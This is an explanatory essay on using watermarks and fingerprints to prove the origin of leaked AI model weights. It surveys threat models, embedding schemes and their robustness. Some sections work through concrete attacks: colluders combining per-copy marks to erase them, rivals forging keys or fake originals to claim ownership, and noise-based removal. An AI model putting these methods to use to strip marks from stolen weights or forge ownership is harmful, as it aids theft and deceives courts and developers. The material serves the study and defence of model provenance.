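# Whether Watermarking Methods Can Verify the Developer of Leaked Model Weights

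## Leaked weights and the claims about their origin

Watermarking hides a signal in a file so that someone with a secret key can later find it and show where the file came from. Researchers developed the technique for images, sound and video, and have been adapting it to neural networks since 2017. One possible use is with leaked models, when files appear online and people have to decide whether to believe a claim that they are the unreleased work of a well-known AI company.

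Such files consist almost entirely of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections. During training, developers save many copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so a leak may contain an early or intermediate version that no customer ever used.

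Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Frontier weights take up terabytes, but they are still a definite set of files that a person can copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes know-how, by contrast, as scattered across source code, conversations and people's heads. Asking whether leaked files are a particular company's model is therefore often more meaningful than asking whether a rival is using that company's ideas.

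*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes that weights can leak through an employee with access or a cyberattack. They can also leak through a business partner's staff. A company that wants to sue, or to have a website take the files down, has to show that they are its property. People responsible for safety need to know whether a dangerous model is now running somewhere without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, or whether the claimed leak is a prank. If someone does harm with the files, their origin also determines whether the developer's security comes into question.

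Under the California act, theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A leak that has hurt nobody falls outside this part of the definition, so the duty to report stolen weights would not by itself make a developer confirm or deny the leak. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

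In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages, and Wright (2026) reported wider suspicion of the company's motives in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*.

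### Four different claims

"These are the company's weights" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

A claim that leaked weights came from a particular developer can mean that the files are a byte-exact copy of the developer's own. If the developer cooperates, this is easy to check without a watermark. The developer and the person holding the leaked files each compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare the results. This check fails if someone has converted the files to another format or changed one number in the last decimal place, because the hash will be different.

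A claim that leaked weights came from a particular developer can mean that the files are a modified copy of the developer's model. The weights in such a copy have been reordered, rescaled or slightly changed, but the model behaves the same or almost the same as before. Some of these changes are function-preserving, which means they leave the outputs exactly the same.

A looser claim is that the files hold a model derived from the developer's. This means someone has trained the developer's weights further (fine-tuning), blended them with another model's (merging), deleted the less important ones (pruning) or stored them at lower numerical precision (quantization). Distillation is harder to classify, because a competitor trains a new model on the old one's outputs and the new model contains none of the old one's weights. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which proposes an ownership test for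 image-generating models, restricts its threat model to adapted copies of stolen weights and examines distillation only as a boundary case.

Showing that weights derive from a company's work also does not prove theft, because many companies publish the weights of some models and keep others private. Suppose a hoaxer downloads a company's published model, fine-tunes it a little and uploads it under the name of the company's secret one. A perfectly accurate test would show that the files derive from the company's work, even though nothing had leaked. Anyone who alleges a leak has to show which of the company's models the files came from, and that this model was not already public.

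Finally, someone may claim that a particular recipient leaked the files. If every recipient got identical weights, no one can tell from the files which of them was the source. The developer would have had to put a different watermark in each copy and record who received it. Even then, the watermark shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it, because someone may have stolen the copy from the recipient. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about marks that tie an AI-made image to a user account. People share accounts and intruders take them over, so the mark does not identify a person with certainty.

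### Who might lie

Most of this research concerns a thief who denies the origin of a stolen model. The thief may attempt a removal attack, which changes the marked model so that the mark becomes undetectable but the model stays useful. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a thief who has the full weights, may know how the test works, and prunes the model or fine-tunes it over several generations to hide its ancestry. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) does not count an attack as successful if it drastically degrades the model, since the thief wanted a good model.

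A hoaxer who uploads an ordinary model under a famous laboratory's name, for attention or to embarrass the laboratory, needs evidence for a false connection. The hoaxer has to forge the laboratory's watermark or obtain a real one by starting from a model that the laboratory has published.

A rival who falsely claims authorship must also forge evidence, but that evidence has to point to the rival. In this ambiguity attack, the rival fabricates a key, a mark or a supposed original so that a second party appears to own the same model. This may be easier than the hoaxer's task, because rivals can choose their own keys. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a version in which a dishonest developer generates and registers a fingerprint that will also match other people's models, then uses it to claim models that independent developers register later. In Shang and colleagues' version, the rival presents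 a close relative of the disputed model, such as its "grandparent", as its parent. That lie is harder to catch than pure invention because the two models really are related.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found that most existing schemes focus on dishonest suspects, and that common ones are vulnerable to dishonest accusers. This matters for leaked weights because anyone who says "this is the secret model of laboratory X" is a kind of accuser, often anonymous and with nothing to lose from being wrong.

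A developer whose weights have leaked may want people to believe they are fake, whether to protect its reputation or to avoid blame for what people do with them. It needs no attack to disown the model, because it holds the original and the key and can decline to produce either. The threat models of Aramoon and colleagues, Shang and colleagues and *Membership is Ownership* leave out this case, because in all of them the true owner wants the test to succeed. The Californian act, as given in AGORA, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false denial of a leak might well fall under that prohibition, but silence probably would not.

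### Marks, fingerprints and errors

Here, a watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately embeds in the model and can detect with a secret key. (Text watermarks mark a model's output and are used to trace the text.) An intrinsic fingerprint is a recognisable property that training leaves in a model without anyone deliberately adding it. In Xu and colleagues' notation, the verifier computes a fingerprint from the model as it stands, $f = F(M)$, while a watermark requires an embedding $M' = \mathrm{Embed}(M, f)$ before release and an extraction $\hat f = \mathrm{Extract}(M')$ afterwards. Their survey uses "fingerprinting" for both, as does much of the recent literature. The distinction matters for leaks because a developer that embedded nothing before the leak can rely only on intrinsic fingerprints.

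GradSigns, a method by Aramoon and colleagues from the era of small image classifiers, is one example of an embedded mark. The owner picks a string of bits as a signature and a secret matrix of numbers as the key. During training, an extra penalty pushes the model to encode the signature in how sensitive its error is to small changes in certain input pixels. When the owner averages these sensitivities over many images and multiplies them by the key, the signs of the results give the bits of the signature. To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the measurement and declares a match if the share of wrong bits is below a threshold.

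GradSigns uses blind detection, meaning that the verifier tests for the mark without the unmarked original. The verifier therefore has to distinguish the mark from everything else in the model. In informed detection, the verifier can subtract the original from the suspect model, which leaves only the mark and any changes the thief made.

Either kind of test can produce a false positive, which links an unrelated model, or a false negative, which misses a related one. Loosening the threshold makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. Suppose that the signature has 16 bits and that an unrelated model produces bits like coin tosses. It matches all 16 by chance once in 65,536 tries. If the test allows up to two wrong bits, so that light fine-tuning does not defeat it, there are 137 acceptable patterns instead of one, and the false positive rate rises to about 1 in 480.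 With 64 bits, the longest signature that Aramoon and colleagues tried, allowing the same proportion of errors (eight bits) gives a rate of roughly 1 in 3.6 billion.

A false positive rate measured on unrelated models does not indicate how often a forger would succeed. A rival who can choose the key after seeing the weights can get a perfect match on any model by flipping the sign of each row of the key matrix that gives the wrong bit.

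*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) evaluates its fingerprint on a benchmark of 149 models built from seven base models. One of the measures it reports is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. AUC is a fair way to compare methods, but it averages over all possible thresholds. Someone judging one set of leaked files has to choose a single threshold and needs the error rates at that threshold.

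### What a verifier has to work with

Much of this research assumes that the suspect model sits behind an API, an interface that lets the verifier send inputs and study outputs but not see the weights. Aramoon and colleagues explain that thieves limit access this way because they do not want to hand over the evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* calls a method semi-black-box if it has this limited access to the suspect model but full access to the source model. Shang and colleagues imagine an owner who first compares behaviour through the API and, once suspicious enough, obtains the suspect model's weights through legal channels.

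Verifying the origin of leaked weights is difficult mainly because outsiders don't have the original model. Anyone can download the suspect model, but the developer has a good reason not to share the original, since every additional copy could leak. Shang and colleagues address this with a trusted authority that receives the owner's model and supporting evidence in confidence. The authority scores the similarity of the two models and declares them related if the score reaches a threshold. The scheme follows the principle that "he who asserts must prove", which works when an owner makes the claim and can submit a model and evidence. When an anonymous uploader makes the claim, the burden of proof in practice falls on the laboratory named.

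An owner can sometimes use a secret as evidence in place of the original. *Membership is Ownership* uses a private subset of the training data and assumes that the thief does not know which examples are in it. For a training set of 50,000 images and a secret subset of 5,000, the chance of guessing the subset exactly is at most $0.1^{5000}$. This bound does not rule out that some other set of images would also pass the test. Revealing a secret to convince a court also creates a risk, because anyone who saw it may be able to use it to find and remove the mark, or to copy the mark into something else.

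### What a convincing test must do

Lists of requirements for watermarks are common and overlap a good deal. Aramoon and colleagues name six and Xu and colleagues five. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds two demands on anyone who reports an ownership result: to say how heavily the model can be altered before the test fails, and whether outsiders can repeat the test. Put together, they come to this:

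| Requirement | What it demands | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The verifier reliably finds the mark in an unaltered marked model | Every claim |
| Harmlessness (also "loyalty") | The mark costs the model little or no performance | The developer's willingness to use it |
| Robustness | The mark survives fine-tuning, pruning, merging and deliberate attack, up to a stated limit | A thief who denies the origin |
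| Stealthiness | Outsiders without the key cannot locate the mark | A thief who wants to cut it out |
| Reliability | Unrelated models almost never pass | Innocent developers |
| Credibility | Nobody can find or fabricate a mark that passes | Hoaxers and rivals |
| Capacity | The mark holds enough bits | Telling recipients apart |
| Efficiency | Checking is cheap | Screening many models |
| Reproducibility | An independent party can repeat the test and get the same answer | Anyone with a reason to lie, the developer included |

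Xu and colleagues do not list credibility separately among their five criteria. Their "reliability" criterion requires that unrelated models not produce similar signatures, which covers accidental matches but does not obviously cover fraud. In a dispute over leaked files, the two have to be treated separately, for the reason explained in the coin-toss calculation.

The capacity requirement is modest by comparison. Ten bits are enough to give each of a thousand recipients a different number, though a mark that has to survive damage needs many more bits to tolerate errors.

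Reproducibility is the only item on the list that is relevant when a developer disowns its own model, and it is the hardest to achieve after a leak. If the test needs a key or an original that only the developer holds, nobody else can repeat it without the developer's help, and outsiders cannot tell an honest refusal to help from a dishonest one. The developer would have to bind itself before any leak, for instance by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the weights at a given date without revealing them.

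## The trade-off between a mark's strength and the damage it does

To embed a mark, a developer has to change its model's weights, and a mark that is easier to find later usually needs a bigger change. Watermarking photographs and recordings involves the same problem. In *Quantization Index Modulation*, Chen and Wornell (2001) describe a conflict between capacity, low distortion and robustness. A designer can get more of one by giving up some of another, and better methods give more robustness for the same capacity and distortion.

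### Adding a pattern or rounding to a grid

Spread-spectrum marking adds a faint, noise-like pattern to the whole file. The change to any single pixel or sound sample is too small to notice, but a detector that knows the pattern can add up a very large number of tiny agreements. Write the original file as a list of numbers $x$, and let $v$ be a secret pattern of length 1. The embedder releases $s = x + av$, where $a$ sets the strength. The detector multiplies the file by the pattern, entry by entry, and sums the results:

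$$s \cdot v = x \cdot v + a$$

The mark contributes $a$, and the original contributes $x \cdot v$ by chance. Chen and Wornell point out that in blind detection this interference limits how much information the mark can carry, even if nobody attacks the file.

Where the pattern goes also matters. Designers put spread-spectrum marks in the parts of an image or recording that people notice, and keep them faint. A mark hidden in detail too fine to see or hear would be easy to remove, because an attacker can discard that detail without noticeably harming the work, and ordinary compression often does.

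Chen and Wornell's alternative, quantization index modulation, rounds the original instead of adding to it. Suppose the file contains the number 7.3. To hide a 0, the embedder rounds it to the nearest whole number, 7. To hide a 1, the embedder rounds it to the nearest number ending in a half, 7.5. The detector checks which of these two grids the number is closer to, so the original value doesn't affect the result. An attacker has to move the number by more than 0.25 to flip the bit. Doubling the grid spacing doubles that distance but quadruples the embedder's average squared error. Chen and Wornell prove that a refined version of this method does as well as any method can against Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and against attackers whose average squared error is limited.

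Theorists give "as well as any method can" a precise meaning by modeling marking as a game. In *On the capacity game of public watermarking systems* (Somekh-Baruch and Merhav, 2002), the embedder may distort the original by some tolerable amount, and the attacker may then add a further amount. The attacker knows the hiding strategy, but the embedder must choose it without knowing the attack. The capacity is the number of bits that survive the worst attack the rules allow.

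*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) derives formulas for this capacity. In some cases, including the important one of small distortions, the capacity is the same whether or not the detector has the original. Blind detection is therefore not inherently weaker. It is weaker with simple additive marks because the embedder knows the original but doesn't use that knowledge. This result is encouraging for leaked weights, since outsiders rarely have the original. But the formulas assume an attacker who only wants to erase a message, so they don't cover a rival who invents a key.

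### How media marks survive removal

In practice, image and sound marks do much worse than one might expect from the theory. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image-marking methods against 34 attacks, with detectors set to a false positive rate of one in 10,000. For the 24 methods that add a multi-bit mark to an existing image, detectors found the mark in 59% of attacked images in the set with the smallest images and 72.5% in the set with the largest.

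Those are averages over all the attacks, and a thief would choose the most effective one. Rotating an image by 30 degrees defeated many methods that withstood compression and noise well. Redrawing the image with a generative model was even more damaging, and reduced the accuracy of the recovered bits nearly to chance for most marks added after an image was made. The redrawn images also scored near the top on automatic measures of visual quality. Marks that an image generator builds in as it creates the picture were much more robust.

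These tests also show the trade-off between the three goals. StegaStamp was among the most robust methods for marking existing images, but it also altered them the most. ChunkySeal hides 1,024 bits but was no more robust than methods that hide 256. Very short marks can be hard to detect when few false positives are allowed. HiDDeN, with 30 bits, detected 82% of marked images at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 1% at a rate of one in 100 million. Anyone accusing a company, or naming it as the source of a leak, would want a rate closer to the stricter one.

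Audio watermarks do no better. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reproduced nine audio schemes and tested them against 22 types of attack in 109 configurations. No scheme withstood them all. A slight pitch shift cut the share of correctly recovered bits to below 0.6 for all nine (guessing gives 0.5), while the audio still scored above 4.0 for quality. Voice-conversion models, which re-create a recording in another voice, reduced the share to about 0.5. These attacks used no knowledge of how the marks worked.

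The most damaging attacks in both studies either shift the content so that the detector checks the wrong places or replace the file with a new one that serves the same purpose, rather than adding noise. Reordering a model's weights is an attack of the first kind. The second kind would require training a new model, which is the expense a thief wanted to avoid, whereas free software can redraw a picture in seconds.

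### Loss in place of visibility

A mark in a model's weights can make the model worse. The usual measure of this damage is the loss, the error that training tries to minimise. Most of the spread-spectrum argument still applies when damage is measured by loss instead of visible distortion.

Take $N$ weights with an average near zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. The developer draws a secret pattern $k$ of $N$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and shifts every weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign:

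$$w' = w + \varepsilon k$$

To test a suspect model blind, the verifier multiplies each weight by its sign, sums, and divides by $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. For a model that has nothing to do with the key, the result scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the marked model, the $N$ small shifts all add up in the same direction, and the expected score is

$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{\sigma\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

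Suppose $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so that the mark changes a typical weight by half a percent. With a million weights the score is 5, which an unrelated model reaches about once in 3.5 million tries. With a hundred million weights the score is 50, and the chance of a coincidence is negligible. Both probabilities assume that the developer fixed the key before seeing the suspect model. A large model can therefore carry a mark that is easy to detect even though it changes each weight very little.

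What does the mark cost? For a small change to the weights, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(w + \varepsilon k) - L(w) \approx \varepsilon\, g \cdot k + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, k^{\top} H k$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Training ends near a minimum, where $g$ is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. In the second term, the random signs make the contributions from pairs of different weights cancel on average. That leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights.

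An attacker who adds independent random noise of typical size $s$ to every weight pays $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ by the same reasoning. If the attacker will accept $c$ times as much extra loss as the mark caused, the noise can have size $s = \varepsilon\sqrt{c}$. A developer with the original subtracts it from the leaked weights and is left with the mark plus this noise. The informed score, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is then

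$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{\varepsilon\sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{c}}$$

Neither $\varepsilon$ nor $H$ appears in the result. A fainter mark is easier to drown, but the attacker's budget, as a multiple of the mark's cost, shrinks by the same proportion. For a hundred million weights, with the values of $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ above:

| Attacker's extra loss, as a multiple of the mark's | Noise, as a share of a typical weight | Informed score | Blind score |
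|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 49.9 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 | 44.7 |
| 4,000,000 | 1,000% | 5 | 5 |

The blind score hardly moves at first because the weights already interfere with it far more than the attacker's noise does. To bring either score down to 5, the attacker has to add noise ten times the size of the weights, which makes the model useless. The formula for loss stops being accurate long before that point. With only a million weights, noise as large as the weights brings the informed score down to 5, but that much noise would still wreck the model. Random noise alone therefore fails as a removal attack on a model with a hundred million weights, and frontier models have far more.

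The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know the key, that the leaked weights are still in their original order, and that the attacker spreads the noise evenly. The last assumption is the weakest. A large model's weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on the loss, and an attacker who can find those directions can add a lot of noise along them. Only the part of the mark in directions the model depends on then survives, and $N$ in the formula falls to roughly the number of those directions. Developers may therefore have to put the mark where noise would damage the model, as the designers of image marks did with images. Fine-tuning, pruning and merging also differ from random noise, so the formula does not predict how well a mark will survive them.

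### A different mark for each recipient

A mark with a score this high can carry plenty of information. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each weight can carry $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/c)$ bits to an informed detector, where $c$ is the loss the attacker accepts divided by the loss the mark itself causes. With a hundred million weights and a $c$ of 10,000, the total is about 7,200 bits, while numbering a thousand recipients takes only ten.

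The simplest way to make per-copy marks is to give each recipient $j$ an independent secret pattern $k_j$. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and tests the difference against every pattern. Each test could match by chance, so running a thousand of them raises the probability of a false accusation at a score of 5 from one in 3.5 million to about one in 3,500. The developer should therefore require a higher score, which is practical with this many weights.

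Per-copy marks also give recipients a new way to attack, because they can pool their copies. Suppose $m$ of them average theirs. Each pattern shrinks to $\varepsilon/m$, and in a test for one member's pattern the other $m-1$ act as noise:

$$\frac{(\varepsilon/m)\,N}{(\varepsilon/m)\sqrt{(m-1)N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{m-1}}$$

If ten conspirators average their copies of a hundred-million-weight model, informed detection, which uses the original weights, still gives a score of about 3,300 for each of them. Reducing that score to 5 would take about four million conspirators. Blind detection is far less effective, because averaging $m$ copies makes the mark $m$ times weaker but leaves the interference from the original weights unchanged. With ten copies the blind score drops from 50 to 5, and with twenty it drops to 2.5, which is too low to prove anything. So a developer can probably trace colluders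 privately, but an outsider without the original weights may not be able to confirm the result.

Colluders can do better than averaging when the patterns contain only $+1$ and $-1$. Three recipients who compare their copies will see at most two values for each weight. If they keep the shared value where the copies agree and the rarer value where they disagree, the resulting file matches each recipient's pattern at only about half the weights, so all three individual scores drop to around zero. The file is no more damaged than an ordinary marked copy.

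A developer who suspects this trick can identify the three colluders by multiplying their patterns together, sign by sign, because the product exactly matches the pattern in the leaked file. With a thousand recipients, there are about 166 million groups of three to check, which is feasible, but the developer has to think of doing it. Drawing the shifts from a bell curve instead of using two fixed values also helps, because the colluders can no longer find the original weight by taking the midpoint between two values.

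Per-copy marks work only if the unmarked master never leaves the developer. A stolen master carries no mark to trace, and a thief who also has a marked copy can subtract one from the other to read the mark. The developer still has to keep the master because informed detection relies on it.

### Marks meant to survive open release

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, set out to prove that a mark can survive an attacker who has the marked weights and can do anything to them. They were considering published models, but someone who downloads a leaked model has the same access to the weights.

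Christ and colleagues put their mark in the biases of the output layer. Each of the $n$ tokens in the vocabulary has one bias, a number that makes that token more or less likely regardless of context. The developer adds an independent random amount to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and keeps the list of amounts, $\Delta$, as the key. To check a suspect model with biases $z$, the developer subtracts the original biases $w$ and computes $(z - w)\cdot\Delta$. The model passes if the result is large enough and $z is not too far from the marked biases. This is spread-spectrum marking with informed detection. Christ and colleagues also show how to estimate $(z - w)\cdot\Delta$ from text alone, by adding up the entries of $\Delta$ for the distinct tokens that appear.

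Embedding the mark moves the biases a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. According to the theorem, an attacker has to move them at least on the order of $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$ to remove it, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 is roughly 60 times as far, ignoring constants. The noise calculation gives a similar result. Noise that raises the loss $c$ times as much as the mark did moves the weights $\sqrt{c}$ times as far, and the score $\sqrt{n/c}$ stays high until $\sqrt{c}$ gets close to $\sqrt{n}$. Christ and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every attack by a sufficiently ignorant attacker, not just random noise.

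The theorem assumes that the attacker has no idea in which direction the developer moved any of the biases. Specifically, after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's best guess about the originals is a bell curve centred on the marked values, with the same spread $\varepsilon$ as the mark. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, since an attacker who knew enough could train a good unmarked model from scratch. They also measure damage to the model by how far the biases end up from the originals. For detection from text, they assume that the attacker changes only the output biases and that the text is varied enough.

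The accompanying proof that unrelated models fail the test appears to contain a mistake. It takes the squared length of $\Delta$ to be at least $0.9\,\varepsilon^2 n^2$, but the squared length is about $\varepsilon^2 n$. This looks repairable, because if the verifier divides the score by $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $z$ and $w$, the result follows a standard normal distribution for any model chosen without knowledge of the key.

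Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two versions of OPT, an open language model, and had another model grade the quality of the text out of 100. Unmarked text scored about 60. They attacked the larger version by adding more random noise to the biases. Noise as strong as the mark left more than 80% of responses detectable when $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.6. Noise five times as strong as the mark defeated the detector but cut the quality score to nearly zero. These tests all used the text detector, so they don't directly measure how well someone with the weights could still detect the mark.

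*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025), the main reply, points out that no prominent open model has biases in its output layer. A developer has to add them to use the scheme, and an attacker can set them back to zero. Because the attacker knows that every original bias was zero, the theorem's assumption that the attacker doesn't know the original values fails completely. The proof may be right, but it does not apply to the models people use. If a developer hid the same kind of pattern in weights that the model needs, the assumption would be more plausible, though still not guaranteed. For example, an attacker who has an earlier unmarked checkpoint knows a good deal about the original weights.

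Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned a marked 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary web text. At a false positive rate of 5%, the text detector found the mark in 98% of outputs before fine-tuning and in 24% after 500 steps. That is a serious failure for recognising AI-written text, but it may not matter much for identifying a leaked file. They had drawn the biases with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 500 steps at common learning rates would change each one by a few hundredths at most. The biases were probably almost intact, and the rest of the network had learned to offset them. If so, a developer comparing weights would still have found the mark easily, unless someone had deleted the layer.

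Later work still mostly aims to mark text but changes where the mark goes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that merging is surprisingly harmful to marks in open models, and proposes a more durable method. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) argue in *OpenStamp* that Christ and colleagues' biases favour the same tokens in every context, so an attacker can work out the pattern from the model's output. They put their mark in the unembedding matrix, the large final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. A thief can't simply delete this layer. When Bakshi and colleagues reset it and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was still 352, against 15 for the marked model.

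The detector compares a text's likelihood under the marked and original models, and it has no formal false positive rate. It also works only if the original matrix stays private, which rules out any model whose unmarked weights are already public. A company that has never released its frontier model can meet that condition, unless the thief also took the unmarked version.

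## How two parties can both appear to own the same marked file

Even if a mark survives every attempt to remove it, it may not settle who owns the file. In *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) showed that a rival can leave the owner's mark alone and fabricate equally convincing evidence of ownership. They argued that anyone can claim any watermarked image unless everyone agrees on rules for making marks.

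Their attack defeats a sensible-sounding procedure that Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003) describe in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*. A judge first tests the disputed file for each claimant's mark. If both marks are there, the judge asks for each claimant's unmarked original. The thief has only had the marked file, so the thief's "original" should contain the owner's mark, while the owner's original should not contain the thief's.

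### Subtracting a mark that nobody added

Take the marked weights from the earlier calculation, $w' = w + \varepsilon k$, where $k$ is the owner's secret pattern of $N$ signs. A rival picks a different pattern, $k_F$, subtracts it from the released weights and calls the result the original:

$$w_F = w' - \varepsilon k_F = w + \varepsilon k - \varepsilon k_F$$

The rival hasn't touched the disputed file. But when the judge subtracts $w_F$ from it, exactly $\varepsilon k_F$ is left, just as subtracting the owner's original leaves exactly $\varepsilon k$. So the judge compares the two originals:

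$$w_F - w = \varepsilon k - \varepsilon k_F$$

Two independent random patterns agree at about half their positions, so $k \cdot k_F$ is tiny compared with $N$. Multiplying the difference by $k$ therefore gives about $\varepsilon N$, which correctly shows that the rival's original contains the owner's mark. But the judge can also subtract in the opposite order and multiply by $k_F$, which again gives about $\varepsilon N$. The owner's original then appears to contain the rival's mark, even though the owner made it before the rival had seen anything.

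For a million weights, the scores are as follows, in standard deviations of what an unrelated key would produce:

| File tested | Original subtracted | Key used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed file | Owner's | Owner's | 1,000 |
| Disputed file | Rival's | Rival's | 1,000 |
| Rival's "original" | Owner's | Owner's | 707 |
| Owner's original | Rival's | Rival's | 707 |

A judge can't reliably identify the true original by comparing the models' quality. The true original never carried a mark, so it should perform best, but the difference may be too small to help. By the earlier approximation, the rival's original, which contains both patterns, has twice as much extra loss as the disputed file, but the owner chose $\varepsilon$ to make this extra loss negligible. The rival can also subtract its pattern at a tenth of the strength. The fake original's extra loss is then only 1% greater than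 the disputed file's, and the owner's original still scores about 100 for the rival's mark. A little extra training could even make the fake original perform better than the true one.

### Choosing the key after seeing the weights

Blind detection doesn't use an original, so there is nothing to fake. Unfortunately, as with GradSigns, a rival can simply pick a key that fits the weights. Let $k_F$ be $+1$ wherever a weight is positive and $-1$ wherever it is negative. Every product of weight and sign is then positive. If the weights follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the blind score is

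$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sigma\sqrt{N}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{N}$$

That score is about 800 for a million weights, even though nobody embedded a mark. The genuine half-percent mark in the earlier example scored only 5 on a model of that size. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja (1998), in *Digital Image Watermarking*, credit Craver's group with the same trick on images, where the attacker picks a mark that is naturally present in the picture.

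A key that copies all the weights' signs would look suspicious. The rival can instead generate a key with coin tosses, then change a few of them so that the key agrees with the weights' signs at 50.3% of positions instead of 50%. The key still looks random by itself, but it gives a score of 5, the same as the genuine mark. The usual odds against a coincidence don't apply, because the rival chose the key to match the weights.

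### Keys that nobody can choose

The obvious remedy is to stop claimants from choosing their keys. In a non-invertible scheme, they have to generate the pattern with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. The function turns an input such as "Developer X, model 4, seed 7193" into $N$ signs. A rival who wants the pattern $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ would need an input that produces it, and almost certainly none exists.

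With informed detection, requiring the pattern to be generated from a name and a number does not prevent a false claim. The rival can honestly generate a pattern from their own name, subtract it from the leaked weights and present the result as the original. Craver and colleagues proposed including a hash of the original in the input. The rival would then need the pattern to make the fake original, but the pattern would depend on that fake original's hash. Blind detection avoids the problem because it doesn't use an original.

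Even so, the rival can try seeds one after another, testing each resulting pattern against the weights. If the false positive rate is $p$, this takes about $1/p$ tries. A score of 6 corresponds to a rate of about one in a billion, so the rival needs about a billion tries, which a single modern graphics processor could probably finish in hours for a million weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a real additive mark in one layer of a language model, with an amplitude of $6\sigma/\sqrt{R}$ for $R$ selected weights. By the formula for the blind score, its expected score is 6 regardless of how many weights carry it. A score that high is unlikely to occur by coincidence, but a rival who is free to choose the key can search for one that reaches it.

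Raising the threshold makes coincidences much rarer, because the chance of one at score $s$ falls roughly as $e^{-s^2/2}$. At a score of about 13 the chance is $2^{-128}$, and a rival making a billion billion tries per second would need more than ten trillion years to find one. The half-percent mark reaches 13 with about 7 million weights. These odds assume a bell curve, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees the same odds for any weights at a threshold of 13.3, if the verifier scales the score by the actual size of the weights.

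The rules must also fix every other detail of the test that a claimant could adjust. Ratakonda and colleagues warn about these "flexible parameters". Suppose the key comes from a one-way function, but claimants may say which million of a model's hundred million weights carry their mark. A rival can generate a key honestly and then list a million positions where it happens to match the weights' signs, which again gives a score of 800. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) also uses the hash to help select the weights, to make this kind of forgery harder in neural networks.

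### Trusted signatures and rare coincidences

Early non-invertible schemes lacked sound proofs. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith report that attacks faster than trying every possibility had already broken both systems that Craver's group proposed, so they formally defined what a scheme must withstand. In their definition, an ambiguity attack takes a file and produces a mark, a key and a supposed original that together pass the detector. A scheme is secure if every efficient attack has at most a negligible probability of success, meaning one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer.

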